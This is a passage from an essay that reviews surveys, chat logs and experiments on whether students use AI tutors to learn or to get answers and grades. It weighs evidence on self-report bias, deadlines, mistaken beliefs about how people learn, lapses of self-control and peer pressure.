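Only about a fifth said they used AI because they learned more with it. In answer to a separate question, 20% said they were less likely to use AI because they would learn more without it. These answers don't show that the other students wanted grades. The list of reasons didn't include getting a better mark, so a student who wanted one would probably have ticked "quality of my work", but so might a student who wanted to become a better writer. A student who uses AI at midnight to understand a proof might tick "instant support" and not the reason about learning.

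The students' own comments are more revealing. One wrote that AI "saves time, can indulge in hobbies instead", which is close to what the film student might say. Another complained, "I'm not using my brain at all." That student disliked how they were using AI, so their behaviour should not be taken as a considered preference.

The poll's sponsor, Kortext, offers software that summarises textbooks and quizzes students on them, so it would presumably like universities to believe that students want AI for studying. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, and a sponsor inventing figures would be unlikely to choose a 19% share for learning.

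The most striking evidence that students want to learn comes from younger ones. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 330 students at three state secondary schools in China about AI tutors for mathematics. When asked what they would want if they were stuck, 65.6% chose hints, 17.5% chose more time to think, 13.9% wanted the tutor to ask what they didn't understand, and only 3.0% wanted the correct answer. In response to an open question about what an AI tutor should never do, 54.9% wrote that it should never give the answer directly.

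Anyone selling a tutor that withholds answers would be glad to quote these figures. But several features of the survey made hints an easy choice:

- The option for hints read "Give me some hints so I can continue thinking". It came with an admirable reason, which few students would want to reject in favour of being handed the answer.
- The open question asked what a tutor should never do "in a learning context". A student could believe that a tutor shouldn't give answers during learning, and still want answers to homework that she regards as a chore.
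- The students were imagining being stuck on a problem, with no deadline and no mark at stake.
- Teachers passed on the invitations. The survey was anonymous, but students may still have had their teachers in mind when they answered.
- Hardly any students in the final year took part, because they were busy with exams. They are the ones most likely to be thinking about marks.

Each of these would lower the figure for answers, so the true share of students who sometimes want the answer is probably well above 3%. The students may still have been sincere in preferring hints when they have time to think, as people who trust a student's calm choices would predict. Li and colleagues warn that preferences could change once students use a real tutor. They would have learned more about the conflict that defines a deeper goal if they had asked about a graded problem set due in an hour.

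The students overwhelmingly preferred hints, but they disagreed about whether the tutor should decide when to give them. Just over half wanted the tutor to start with small hints when it noticed they were stuck and gradually give more help, while about a quarter wanted help only when they asked for it.

### How much students flatter themselves

Psychologists call the tendency to give respectable answers social desirability bias. Researchers can look for it by including statements that would be admirable if true but are true of almost nobody, such as "I have never truly disliked anyone." People who agree with many of these are probably flattering themselves in their other answers too. Davidson and colleagues gave such statements to 176 undergraduates along with their own questionnaire. Students who agreed with many of the statements answered the questions about studying only slightly differently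 from everyone else.

This is mildly reassuring, but the method can only detect bias that varies from person to person. If every student exaggerated a love of learning by the same amount, the researchers would find nothing. Those students were also answering general questions about their studies, for extra course credit, whereas a question about AI can amount to asking someone to confess.

In the British poll, 12% of students said they had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, and 15% considered this acceptable. Since most students don't approve of it, some who had done it may not have said so. The most common reason for being wary of AI, given by 42%, was the risk that their university would accuse them of cheating. Students worried about this have a reason to answer carefully even in an anonymous poll.

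### What teachers say about students

Teachers are often more sceptical about students' motives than students are. For *Faculty Perceptions of Grades*, Hadsell and MacDermott surveyed American economics teachers in 2008, using a version of LOGO written for faculty, and received 816 replies. Of the respondents, 89% agreed that most students wouldn't learn the material without regularly scheduled exams, and 91% thought grades were useful incentives. Only 15% would have preferred to teach a course without grades.

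In these answers, the teachers were predicting what students would do, which isn't quite the same as saying that students want the grade. A student might want to learn from all five of her courses, but if only four have exams, she will probably neglect the fifth. Her lecturer would be right that she needed an exam to make her study, but that wouldn't mean she had no wish to learn. Hadsell and MacDermott also point out that economists may be unusually ready to explain behaviour by incentives. Only about one in seven of those contacted replied.

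The economists reported doing something rather different in class. Only 28% often or always told students how important it was to study for good grades, while 85% often or always encouraged questions that went beyond the tests. A student in such a class would mostly hear that learning matters, then sit an exam written by someone who thinks that only exams make people learn. She might well come to express learning-oriented attitudes but keep grade-oriented habits, as the American students of 1994 did.

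Less formal claims by teachers deserve more caution. *Why Do Students Take Your Course?*, from Faculty Focus, a publication for college teachers, says that most students will answer "an A" when asked what they want from a course. It gives no figures, and it also lists comic reasons for choosing a course, such as having a boyfriend in the class. A student who answers "an A" may also take the question to be about what a lecturer can give her.

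According to Placier, two researchers argued in 1988 that many professors believe good grades must mean something because they received good grades themselves. Such a professor got his grades by learning, so he has no reason to see much conflict between wanting to learn and wanting an A. He may find it hard to imagine the film student, for whom passing statistics and understanding it are separate things.

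Teachers can also decide what students' goals should be without asking. Faculty Focus' *Learning Goals Faculty and Students Don't Agree* says that most faculty, if asked whether learners should help set the educational agenda, would quickly answer no because faculty have the knowledge and expertise. That expertise is a good reason for a statistics lecturer to decide which methods the course should cover, but it gives him no special knowledge of why the film student is taking it.

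### What students say about one another

Students are as suspicious of their classmates as teachers are. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, surveyed 1,201 undergraduates at Dartmouth, a selective American college, 332 students about to start there, and a national sample of 1,003 college students. They asked how students used AI themselves and how their peers used it. Whitford (2026), in *Students Say They Don't Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*, gives these results for the national sample:

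| Use of AI | Students who say they do it | Students who say their peers do it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting text with little editing | 8% | 50% |
| Getting problem-set answers without trying to understand them | 11% | 49% |
| Drafting essays | 23% | 54% |
| Outlining papers or projects | 35% | 50% |
| Summarising readings | 39% | 60% |
| Explaining difficult concepts | 61% | 58% |

The gap is very large for the uses that students would be ashamed of, and it disappears for the one they would happily admit to. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon think that students hiding their own cheating certainly explains part of the gap. They also suggest that students may overestimate how often their peers cheat, or may be describing the worst thing they have seen any classmate do.

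A rough calculation shows how this last explanation could work. Suppose that 11% of students really take problem-set answers without trying to understand them, and that each student knows the habits of six classmates. The chance that at least one of the six does it is 1 − 0.89⁶, or about 50%. That is almost exactly the share who said that their peers do it, so all the students could be answering honestly and accurately.

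But the same reasoning fails for the other uses. If 23% of students draft essays with AI, about 79% should know at least one classmate who does, yet only 54% said their peers did. For using AI to explain concepts, the figure should be over 99%, but it was 58%. So the explanation works only if students think of the worst offender when asked about cheating and of a typical classmate when asked about anything else. They might, because people remember and talk about cheating. Still, it seems more likely that all three explanations are partly right.

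The order of the questions may also have contributed. Dartmouth (2026) notes that students answered questions about their peers before questions about themselves. Someone who has just said that her classmates copy and paste might be keener to distinguish herself from them.

None of this shows what the peers want. A classmate who sees the night-shift student paste in answers at nine o'clock may not know that the student starts work at ten and already understands the material, so he sees someone who doesn't care about learning. If he did the same thing, he would know his own reasons and might not consider it cutting corners.

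These beliefs, even when wrong, can also change what students do. In the national sample, 39% felt they had to use AI because their peers did, compared with 14% of the students about to start at Dartmouth. A student who would rather do her own work may delegate it because she thinks half the class is delegating and doesn't want to fall behind. Her classmates then see one more person who seems to want only the grade. So a class could end up delegating more than most of its members would like.

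Dartmouth recommends telling students what their peers report, in the hope of relieving the pressure. That makes sense if most of the gap comes from students overestimating how much others cheat. If most of it comes from students hiding their own cheating, the university would be reassuring them with figures that are too low, and students who had watched their friends finish problem sets would know the figures were wrong.

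### Who speaks for the student

People who say what students want have usually seen only part of what students do, and most have something to gain from one answer or the other.

| Who is speaking | What they can observe | What they may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | Questions in class, finished work, exam results | "Students want to learn" gives their subject a willing audience, while "students want grades" justifies exams and rules |
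| Universities and schools | Enrolments, marks, misconduct cases | "Students want to learn" makes a degree look like more than a certificate, and a restrictive tutor look like a service |
| Parents | Choices of course, moods and habits at home | "My child wants to learn" reassures them about the fees, while "my child needs the grade" supports pressure to compete |
| AI companies | Requests from very many students, and the modes they choose | "Students want to learn" helps to sell tutors to schools, while "students know what they want" helps to keep users |
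| Classmates | What friends say and do near a deadline | "Everyone else cheats" provides an excuse, a grievance or a flattering comparison |

Teachers see the most of a student's thinking, at least in a small class, but they see her only in their own subject and rarely see what she does in the evenings. Teachers' judgements are also used outside their own classrooms. For example, education experts wrote the learning goals for the tests of Google's LearnLM.

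Universities observe much less about any one student but have more at stake. In introducing its survey of American faculty on AI, Elon University (2026) describes initiatives it has launched to promote higher education's "essential role" in preparing people for an AI revolution. That role would be harder to promote if students came mainly for the certificate. Dartmouth has a similar stake, and it paid for the survey in which most students say they use AI to learn, though it also published what they said about their peers.

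Parents know a student's history better than anyone else on the list, but they don't usually see the coursework. They may also have shaped the attitudes they report. Rabow and colleagues found that students learned from their parents to put grades first, so a mother who says her son cares only about his GPA may have taught him to.

Unlike the others, AI companies can observe the request itself, typed in private by someone who isn't trying to impress a teacher. They could also count how many students ask for an explanation after getting an answer. But a company that sees the film student's eight-word request doesn't see her timetable, exam results or rough cut.

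Claims about students' goals are more believable when they go against the speaker's interests. A tutoring company would be credible if it reported that most of its users only wanted answers, as would a university that admitted that many of its students came for the certificate. Similarly, a student who tells a researcher that she only wants to pass is more convincing than one who says she loves learning, because wanting only to pass is the less respectable answer. This doesn't always apply, since students may look better to their friends if they seem not to care. And if an assistant gives solutions only to students who say that they just want to pass, any student who wants solutions has a reason to say so, including the trainee nurse.

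## What students do when an AI will give the answer

In the Chinese survey of secondary students, only 3% said they would want the correct answer if stuck on a problem. Logs of real conversations with AI tutors show very different behavior. They record what students typed when they had work to do, so they don't depend on how students describe themselves, but they leave out students' reasons.

### How often students go for the answer

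*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 conversations, containing 12,650 messages, from four university courses in the sciences and computing. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) Three courses offered optional tools that mostly guided students with questions and hints. The fourth, in computer science, encouraged students to use an unrestricted assistant for all their coursework.

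The researchers had GPT-5 judge whether students were exploring the material, for example by asking how a process works, or seeking answers.

| Type of conversation | Guided tools | Unrestricted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-seeking | 66.5% | 92% |
| Mixed | 18% | 6% |
| Exploratory | 15.5% | 2% |

Even with tools designed for discussion, students were mainly seeking answers in about two thirds of conversations. But seeking answers can be a way of studying. One of the guided tools, which gave medical science students practice with past exam questions, scored lowest for learning orientation of the five tools in the study, yet Kobler and colleagues accept that those students were using it properly, to test themselves. Only a lecturer and a teaching assistant from the research team checked GPT-5's labels, so no student had a say in what counted as learning.

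It is also hard to tell how much of this was delegation. GPT-5 judged 72% of the conversations with the exam-practice tool to be about assignments, while the human raters judged 7% to be. Across all the tools, the raters saw no sign of copied assignment questions in 81% of the conversations they checked.

### Deadlines and course design

Students used the optional tools mostly when exams were close. One biochemistry tutor had 59.7% of its semester's use in a single exam week, and the most evenly used optional tool still had 41.1% in its busiest week. Students in the computer science course, where AI was part of the weekly work, spread their use across the semester. Kobler and colleagues conclude that how a course deploys an AI is a better predictor of how students use it than students' preferences or the system's design.

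This would fit Becker's explanation of why Kansas students worked for grades, which also gave more weight to the situation than to the student's character. But the researchers did not measure students' preferences, and they say they lack students' own accounts of their motives. The computer science course also differed from the others in its subject, its students and its lack of hints, so any of these could explain the 92%.

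The biochemistry course allows a closer comparison, because the same students used two tutors in turn. The first would give an answer if pressed, while the second kept asking guiding questions until students showed that they understood. On a scale from 0 (going along with every hint) to 1 (demanding the answer every time), resistance was 0.16 with the first tutor and 0.33 with the second. The second tutor's strictness may have annoyed the students, but they also used it later in the semester, when they were probably more tired and short of time.

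The surge before exams is weak evidence that students wanted to avoid learning. A student revising for an exam usually has nothing to hand in, so an answer helps only if the student remembers or understands it. Even someone who asks for twenty answers the night before is studying, though perhaps badly.

### Why students ignore a tutor's questions

In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined whether students go along with a tutor's hints and questions. They used 9,490 chats from nine collections. Five collections come from chatbots that real students used. The other four are benchmarks for testing or training AI tutors, two of which involved no real students. A language model scored how far students followed the tutor's lead, from −1 (the student sets the direction) to +1 (the student follows).

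| Source of the chats | Average score |
|---|---|
| Four benchmarks | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| Khan Academy maths tutor | 0.68 |
| English writing tutor | 0.36 |
| Science and engineering tutor | 0.30 |
| Coding assistant without hints | −0.02 |
| Maths assistant without hints | −0.07 |

The Khan Academy score is high partly because someone selected those chats to show AI being used well. Outside those chats, real students were much less cooperative than those in the benchmarks. A developer who tests a tutor only on benchmarks could therefore think that students will answer its questions when many will ignore them. Students who ignore a chatbot don't risk seeming rude, as they would with a human tutor.

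Neagu and colleagues argue that ignoring the tutor needn't harm learning, and the students in their examples don't seem to have been avoiding the work. One asked whether they could solve a quadratic equation using a different method from the one the tutor had suggested, and scored −0.5. Another received a full solution and replied with their own working, perhaps to check it, and scored −1.

Researchers call it instrumental help-seeking when students ask for just enough help to do a task themselves, and executive help-seeking when they try to get someone else to do it. Neagu and colleagues say the chat alone can't show which kind a low score reflects. A student who has been stuck for hours may need a direct answer to keep learning. But they didn't test what anyone learned, so they can't say how often ignoring the tutor is harmless. Their coding chats also come from the same computer science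 dataset that Kobler and colleagues sampled, so the two papers aren't independent evidence about that course.

### A chatbot or a worked example

Students don't always choose the AI when they have an alternative. Hahn, Falkenberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics*, ran a trial with 86 students in an electrodynamics course at the University of Göttingen. They randomly assigned the course's nine classes to three kinds of study material:

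- the ordinary lecture script
- a PDF with a worked example, which solves a model problem step by step and explains the reasoning
- a chatbot that took students through the same worked example, asked them questions and answered theirs

All three groups improved on a test of the concepts, and their gains didn't differ significantly. Students rated the chatbot easier to use than the script, but not more valuable for learning.

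The students later had compulsory homework on a different physical law, and could use a PDF worked example, a chatbot version, both or neither. Of the 46 who had been in the trial and reported their choice, 62% to 71% of each group used only the PDF, and at most 8% of any group used only the chatbot.

A student in a hurry would prefer the PDF because it shows the whole solution at once, whereas the chatbot keeps stopping to ask questions. A student who wanted to learn also had good reason to prefer the PDF. Four weeks after the trial, the PDF group averaged 81% on the concept test and the chatbot group 72%. The difference wasn't significant, and only 57 of the 86 students had taken all the tests, but the results give no reason to think that students who chose the PDF were giving up learning to save time.

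The students reported their own choices. The question covered only these two materials, so a student who had ChatGPT do the homework would have counted as using neither.

### An experiment that paid students for knowledge

The best evidence that students will use an ordinary chatbot to learn comes from the experiment that Contractor and Reyes ran at Middlebury College, an American liberal arts college, in spring 2025. They advertised "a study on learning" without mentioning AI, and 211 undergraduates took part. It worked as follows:

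1. Each student received one of three technical topics (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and took a short test on it. Most knew very little.
2. They had up to 35 minutes to study the topic and write an essay of about 500 words. Chance decided who could use AI, and those students found a ChatGPT account already open on their computers.
3. Everyone then took an unaided test of five questions.
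4. About a week later, everyone took an unaided test of ten questions and wrote another essay without AI. Nobody had warned them about these.

Students earned a lottery ticket for each correct test answer and each point of essay quality, and thirty tickets won $100 each.

On the first test, students without AI got 56.3% of the questions right, and access to AI added 7.2 percentage points. A week later, students without AI got 50.0% right, and the gain from earlier access was 3.9 points. The later gain is less certain, since chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. Some students broke the rules during the first test, more of them in the group with AI. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain about a fifth of the first gain, but nobody broke the rules a week later.

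About 70% of the students who could use AI did so. A research assistant read their chats and found that 61% of these users asked only for support, such as help with understanding, 9% only had AI do the work for them, and 27% did both. The rest went off topic. The 9% handed in much better essays than students without AI, but their advantage had disappeared a week later. Only about six students were in this group, so their results are little more than an illustration.

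The experiment rewarded knowledge directly, through the tickets for test answers, and removed most of the usual reasons to delegate, so it doesn't show that 61% of students prefer learning to delegation. Students who finished early had to wait until 50 minutes had passed, so the film student couldn't have left to work on her rough cut. The topics were new to nearly everyone, so hardly any participants were like the night-shift student. Supervisors were also watching.

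Even so, 36% of the users had AI do at least some of the work. They had a reason to, since a good essay could earn up to ten tickets and the first test only five. The share would probably be higher in ordinary coursework, where a student can also save an evening's work. Contractor and Reyes say that many students likely use AI to save time, and that their results don't show whether wider use of AI would raise learning overall.

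The experiment also tested how well students can judge AI's effect on their scores. After the final test, each student estimated how many questions they would have got right in the other group. Those who had worked without AI thought access would have raised their scores by 25.5 points, more than six times the measured effect. Those with access estimated a gain of 3.0 points, which was close to the measured effect. So trying AI on the task seems to have corrected students' expectations, on average. But they were estimating the effect of having access to AI, which most had used for explanations, so their accuracy doesn't show that students know how much they lose by delegating an essay.

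In the chats, 29% of students with access asked the AI to draft text, but only 17% reported doing so a week later. Some may have forgotten, and others may have been too embarrassed to admit it.

### Whether students who care about rewards use AI more

In *Motivations for Using AI Tools in an Introductory Programming Class*, Varone, Fudge and colleagues (2026) expected students with the strongest outside motives to use AI most, as one might if students delegate because they care more about grades than the subject. The students were American undergraduates learning Python, most of whom were taking the course because their degree required it. The researchers surveyed their reasons for learning to program and compared the answers with logs from the course's own chatbot, which would explain a concept or write a full solution.

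Students had 39% fewer sessions with the chatbot for each extra point of extrinsic motivation (learning for the sake of some further result) on a seven-point scale. They had 25% more sessions for each extra point of intrinsic motivation (interest in programming itself), though this result was less certain.

The survey produced only 26 usable responses, and students may have gone to other chatbots for answers. Extrinsic motivation is also broader than grade orientation. The scale also covers people who study something because it serves a goal they value, so the trainee nurse could score high on it.

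The number of sessions is also a poor measure of delegation. A student who pastes in a problem set and takes the code needs only one session, while a curious student might come back ten times. The logs contain both kinds of use. One student asked for help with the first step of an exercise and told the chatbot not to give the code. Others pasted in whole questions, including one that asked them to reflect on whether they had been prepared for the assignment.

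In a preliminary count, about half the requests were for finished solutions and about a third were for help with understanding. Students who mostly asked for solutions tended to get lower midterm grades. However, Varone and colleagues found no significant link between students' motives and the kind of help they asked for. Other research has linked motives to how often students use AI. *Self-Reported AI Usage for Learning in Computer Science Education* (2026) cites a finding that students with mastery goals use it less often than students with stronger avoidance goals.

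### Choosing courses for the grade

Cornell University accidentally made it easier to observe how students choose between interest and marks. In 1996, its Faculty Senate voted to publish the median grade in each course online and print it on students' transcripts. *Grade Information and Grade Inflation* (Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman, 2009) reports that the university hoped students would become more willing to take strictly graded courses, since anyone reading the transcript could see that a B in such a course was a good result. But by 2009 the medians still weren't on transcripts, so employers reading a transcript couldn't see which courses were lenient, although students could.

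Students moved towards lenient courses once median grades were published. Bar and colleagues, quoted in Conversable Economist's *grade inflation evidence from two policies* (2014), say that students opted out of courses they would have chosen if grades hadn't mattered. *Quest for Knowledge and Pursuit of Grades* (2005), an earlier paper by two of them, Bar and Zussman, used more than 800,000 records of students taking courses between 1990 and 2004. Before the medians were published, a course's past median made no difference to how many students enrolled. Afterwards, a median one full grade higher, such as an A instead of a B, was associated with about 18% more enrolment. Students with high SAT scores were less attracted to lenient courses than other students.

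This is closer than most AI logs to the conflict that defines a deeper goal, because students seem to have given up a course they liked for a better mark. But the effect was modest. If a strict course attracted 50 students, a similar lenient one would attract about 59, so most students' choices must have depended on other things. The effect also disappeared when Bar and Zussman included small courses and courses that ran every semester, many of which were compulsory. They couldn't rule out that a high median grade reflected good teaching, in which case some students may have switched to learn more. Students who switched to an easier course may also still have wanted to learn what it taught.

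### One log, three students

Suppose the nurse, the film student and the night-shift student all use a tutor that gives hints. At nine in the evening, each pastes in the problem set due at midnight. The tutor asks which statistical test suits the first problem, and each student ignores the question and asks for the answer. Kobler and colleagues would probably classify all three conversations as answer-seeking, and Varone and colleagues would count the requests as executive help-seeking. Yet the nurse wants to learn and has run out of time, the film student wants to pass, and the night-shift student already knows the method.

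As an invented example, suppose a class of 100 has 50 students like the nurse, 30 like the film student and 20 like the night-shift student. On the night of the deadline, 80% of the first group and 90% of each of the other two ask for solutions, which makes 40, 27 and 18 requests, or 85 in all. Students like the nurse make up 50% of the class and send 47% of the requests, so a request for solutions is hardly any evidence that the student doesn't want to learn.

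The same request would be much more informative a week before the deadline. Suppose only 10% of students like the nurse ask for solutions then, while the others behave as before. The three groups would send 5, 27 and 18 requests, so only a tenth would come from students like the nurse. But the timing still doesn't help distinguish the film student from the night-shift student, because both want solutions on any day. To tell them apart, someone would have to find out what they already know.

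So researchers would need several kinds of data to tell the three apart. They might expect results like these:

| What researchers could observe | Trainee nurse | Film student | Night-shift student |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unaided test before the request | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| A request made a week before the deadline | Hints | Solutions | Solutions |
| What the student does with the solutions later | Works through them on a free day | Never opens them again | Never opens them again |
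| The same problem set with no marks attached | Still wants to do it | Skips it | Skips it |

Some studies have collected part of this evidence. *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning* (2026) followed a course with in-class exams. Students who had used LLMs on the early assignments did worse on the first midterm than those who hadn't, and most students then seemed to adjust how they used LLMs. The nurse would adjust because he had learned too little, but the film student might adjust because she had nearly failed. An exam that counts towards the grade gives both of them a reason to study, so their behaviour after it doesn't show which of them wants to learn.

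Asking students to compare what they do with what they think is best also helps only a little. In *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026), the share of physics students who said they used LLMs to get solutions more often than was best for learning rose from 53% before a lesson on LLMs to 75% after it. The film student could say the same without regret, because the question was about what is best for learning and she has other priorities. Researchers would also need to ask whether students wished they used LLMs less.

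An experiment could give better evidence. A university could test students on the method, then randomly give some an extra week and tell others that the problem set carries no marks. If extra time eliminated many requests for solutions, deadlines would explain those requests. If many students who had failed the test dropped the work once it carried no marks, the grade was probably their main reason for doing it.

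This would show roughly how many students of each kind a course has, but not which kind is using the assistant at a given moment. To tell, the assistant would need the student's test results, timetable and months of chats. Kobler and colleagues warn that schools could use measures like theirs to monitor students inappropriately, and a tutor that collected all this to find out what a student really wants would carry the same risk.

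## Whether taking the answer is a mistake, a lapse, a response to pressure or a choice

Suppose the trainee nurse tells a friend in September that he wants to learn statistics properly. In October he pastes a problem set into an AI assistant and hands in the solutions it gives. If he meant what he said, there are at least four possible explanations, and each calls for a different response.

| Explanation | Why he takes the answer | What would help |
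|---|---|---|
| Mistake | He thinks that reading solutions teaches him about as much as working them out | Accurate information |
| Lapse | He planned to do the work, but on the night he prefers the shortcut | A limit that he asks for in advance |
| Pressure | His classmates use AI, though he would rather that nobody did | A rule for the whole class |
| Choice | He knows what he is giving up and thinks the evening is worth more | Nothing, as far as his own good is concerned |

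Companies selling tutors that withhold answers have a reason to explain taking the answer as a mistake or a lapse, because in both cases the student is failing by his own standards. Companies whose assistants give solutions would rather call every request a choice.

### Students who misjudge what teaches them

Louis Deslauriers and colleagues published the best-known evidence of this kind of mistake in 2019. For 11 weeks of a physics course at Harvard, an experienced instructor taught everyone in the usual way. In the twelfth week, a randomly chosen half of the students worked on problems in an active class, while the other half heard a polished lecture on the same material. The groups then swapped for the next class. Students learned more in the active classes but felt they had learned less. Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that learning and the feeling of learning were "strongly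 anticorrelated".

ANU's *Actively engaged students don't realise how much they're learning* lists three reasons the researchers gave. A good lecture flows smoothly, beginners are poor judges of their own progress, and students may not realise that struggling with something hard is how active learning works. An AI's worked solution also flows smoothly, so the nurse could follow every line and wrongly conclude that he could have written it.

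Students don't always make this mistake. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar trial with 146 second-year medical students. The students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test after interactive sessions than after lectures, and their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations higher. They had already taken team-based classes in their first year, whereas the Harvard students, as Boise State University points out, had little experience of such teaching. So the misjudgement may fade as students get used to working this way. Deslauriers also says that course evaluations went up in the Harvard courses that switched to active learning.

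Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab found a similar mismatch when an AI did the teaching. People learned to control a vehicle in a parking simulator, and some received personalised AI training that encouraged them to practise reversing. This group found reversing uncomfortable and frustrating, and rated their training as less helpful than other participants rated ordinary training, but they ended up better at the task. In another of the lab's experiments, people answered chemistry questions with help from various language models. The models they rated as helpful didn't always lead to more correct answers, apparently because people trusted a confident tone.

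These results show that people can misjudge which kind of teaching works, but not that students think handing in an AI's work teaches them much. Many students seem to know that it doesn't. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon report that 92% of students agree that using AI is harmful to writing, and in their national sample 23% said they drafted essays with it. If both figures held for the same group, at least 15% of students would draft essays with AI while believing it harms writing. They could still underestimate the harm. Similarly, students who worked without AI in Contractor and Reyes's experiment greatly overestimated how much it would have raised their scores.

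If the nurse is making a mistake, the remedy is to correct it. TheScienceBreaker's *Are students learning as much as they think they are* advises teachers to tell students that their struggle is a sign of deep learning. A short ungraded test the next morning would probably be more persuasive to the nurse, because it would show him what he couldn't do. If he believed the result and still asked for solutions the following week, he would need a different remedy.

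### Students who give in on the night

A student who lapses wants one thing in advance and another at the time. People who expect this of themselves sometimes try to prevent it. In 2002, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch described a course at MIT in which professionals had to write three papers and could choose their own deadlines, with a penalty for lateness. They could have chosen the last day of the course for all three and still handed the papers in early. Most set earlier deadlines, which makes sense if they expected to put the work off. However, a class whose teacher set evenly spaced deadlines got better marks, so the students who chose their own may not have made them strict enough.

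A later field experiment, published in 2020 by Alberto Bisin and Kyle Hyndman, also found that many students wanted to set themselves deadlines, but the deadlines didn't seem to make them more likely to finish their tasks. Wanting such a limit is therefore better evidence that a student expects to lapse than that the limit will help.

In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave students on a large programming course an AI assistant that explained concepts without writing code. It also had a "See Solution" button, which the teachers said students were welcome to use. Of the 885 students who took part, half pressed it for at least one of three tasks and 14% pressed it for all three.

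Running out of time probably wasn't the main reason students pressed the button. Of those who started on the last day, 50% pressed it, the same share as among students who had started six days earlier. Only those who began on the day the work came out pressed it less, at 35%. Pressure from classmates is also an unlikely explanation, because the tasks counted for only 0.1% of the course grade.

Students most often said they were stuck or wanted to check their work, and some were curious about what the AI would write. But one admitted, "I honestly just got lazy", and another told the teachers, "don't give us the option to be lazy." The second student was asking for a limit, as someone who lapses would. Kapoor and colleagues don't say how many others felt the same way.

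Interviews suggest that lapses are common in work that matters more. Fu, Lin and colleagues interviewed 23 students at an American university for *Everyone's using it, but no one is allowed to talk about it* (2026). Most knew that relying on AI could harm their learning and had set themselves limits, but they often broke those limits under deadlines and stress. One student described uploading the homework with ten minutes left, still not understanding it. AI can also add to the time pressure, as with another student who would put off a reading until about 11 p.m., with the work due at 11:59, because AI could summarise it quickly.

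Using AI may also make the next lapse more likely. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people. Those who had AI help for about ten minutes and then lost it did worse, and gave up more often, than those who had never had it. If this effect lasted from one week to the next, the nurse would find the second problem set harder to stick with because he had delegated the first. Liu and colleagues raise the possibility that such effects build up, but their experiments tested only brief use.

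The remedy for a lapse is the help the student has asked for, and some students do ask. In Times Higher Education, students urged teachers to block their access to AI while they were learning and practising, because it was "too tempting" to do what was easier and faster. *SwitchTube* (2026), a paper on tools that help people limit their own use of apps, reports that stricter tools generally reduce screen time more, as users expect, whereas Apple's Screen Time lets people easily ignore the limit they set. A study mode that the nurse can switch off at eleven at night has the same weakness. He might do better with one he could lock in September until the end of term.

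Some students who lapse will never ask for a lock. Conly would probably want to stop them anyway if the harm were serious enough. But when a student asks for the answer, an assistant can't easily tell whether he is breaking his own resolution or has changed his mind.

### Students who use AI because others do

A student under pressure would do his own work if his classmates did theirs. Suppose he values what he learns from doing the problem sets at 4 and the free time he gets from delegating them at 1, and that employers compare him with his classmates. If he delegates while they do their own work, he gets ahead, which he values at 2. If he does his own work while they delegate, he falls behind and loses 5.

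| | Classmates do their own work | Classmates delegate |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse does his own work | 4 | −1 |
| The nurse delegates | 3 | 1 |

With these invented numbers, the nurse does his own work if the other students do theirs, and delegates if they delegate. When everyone delegates, each student gets 1, although each would get 4 if they could all agree to stop delegating. If an assistant refused only the nurse, his payoff would fall from 1 to −1, leaving him worse off by his own standards even though he sincerely wants to learn.

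The best evidence of this kind of pressure comes from parents. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, ran experiments with about 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The main one worked as follows:

1. All the parents read that advanced AI improves performance on writing and language tasks while people are using it.
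2. Half of them, picked at random, also read about a field experiment in which high-school students who had used GPT for learning scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning when later tested without AI.
3. Each parent then imagined that 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their region used AI. For each case, they gave the most they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their own child. The researchers designed the payments so that parents had a reason to answer honestly.

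Chicago Booth's *Parents Worry About Their Kids Using AI* reports that parents would pay $1.83 more for each 10-percentage-point rise in the share of other teenagers using AI. A rise from 20% to 80% therefore increased what they would pay by about $11, or more than 60%. This implies they would pay very roughly $18 at 20% and $29 at 80%, both well below the $60 at which the Becker Friedman Institute's *Social Pressure Drives Parents to Adopt AI that May Harm Students* (2025) values the subscription.

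The warning about harm made parents who read it much more likely to think that AI could damage children's skills, and to support banning it in schools. But they were willing to pay almost as much for it as before. So a parent could think that AI was bad for teenagers, want schools to ban it, and still buy it.

Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that parents were mainly responding to social pressure, rather than treating other families' use of AI as a sign that it was good. In follow-up experiments, telling parents that more teenagers used AI didn't significantly change how good they thought AI was or how important they considered core skills.

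Parents' stated reasons fit this conclusion less well. Among those who supported a ban but let their own child use AI, only 20% said they feared the child would fall behind. More than 70% of parents said AI would help their child in the short run, even though it might do harm later. Some may have been thinking of a competitive advantage, but others may simply have wanted the homework to go better. Each parent also answered for all four levels of use in turn, which may have prompted them to change the amount each time.

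The study measures parents, who may worry more than their children about falling behind and don't have to do the homework. The evidence from students is weaker. Many students in the Dartmouth survey felt they had to use AI because their peers did. Software engineering students in *LLM Use, Cheating, and Academic Integrity in Software Engineering Education* (2026) described AI use as normal in their year and felt pressure to conform or stay competitive. Students seem to have a fairly accurate sense of how common AI use is. Contractor and Reyes found that students thought 65.2% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, when the true figure was 61.6%.

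### Whether students would ban AI

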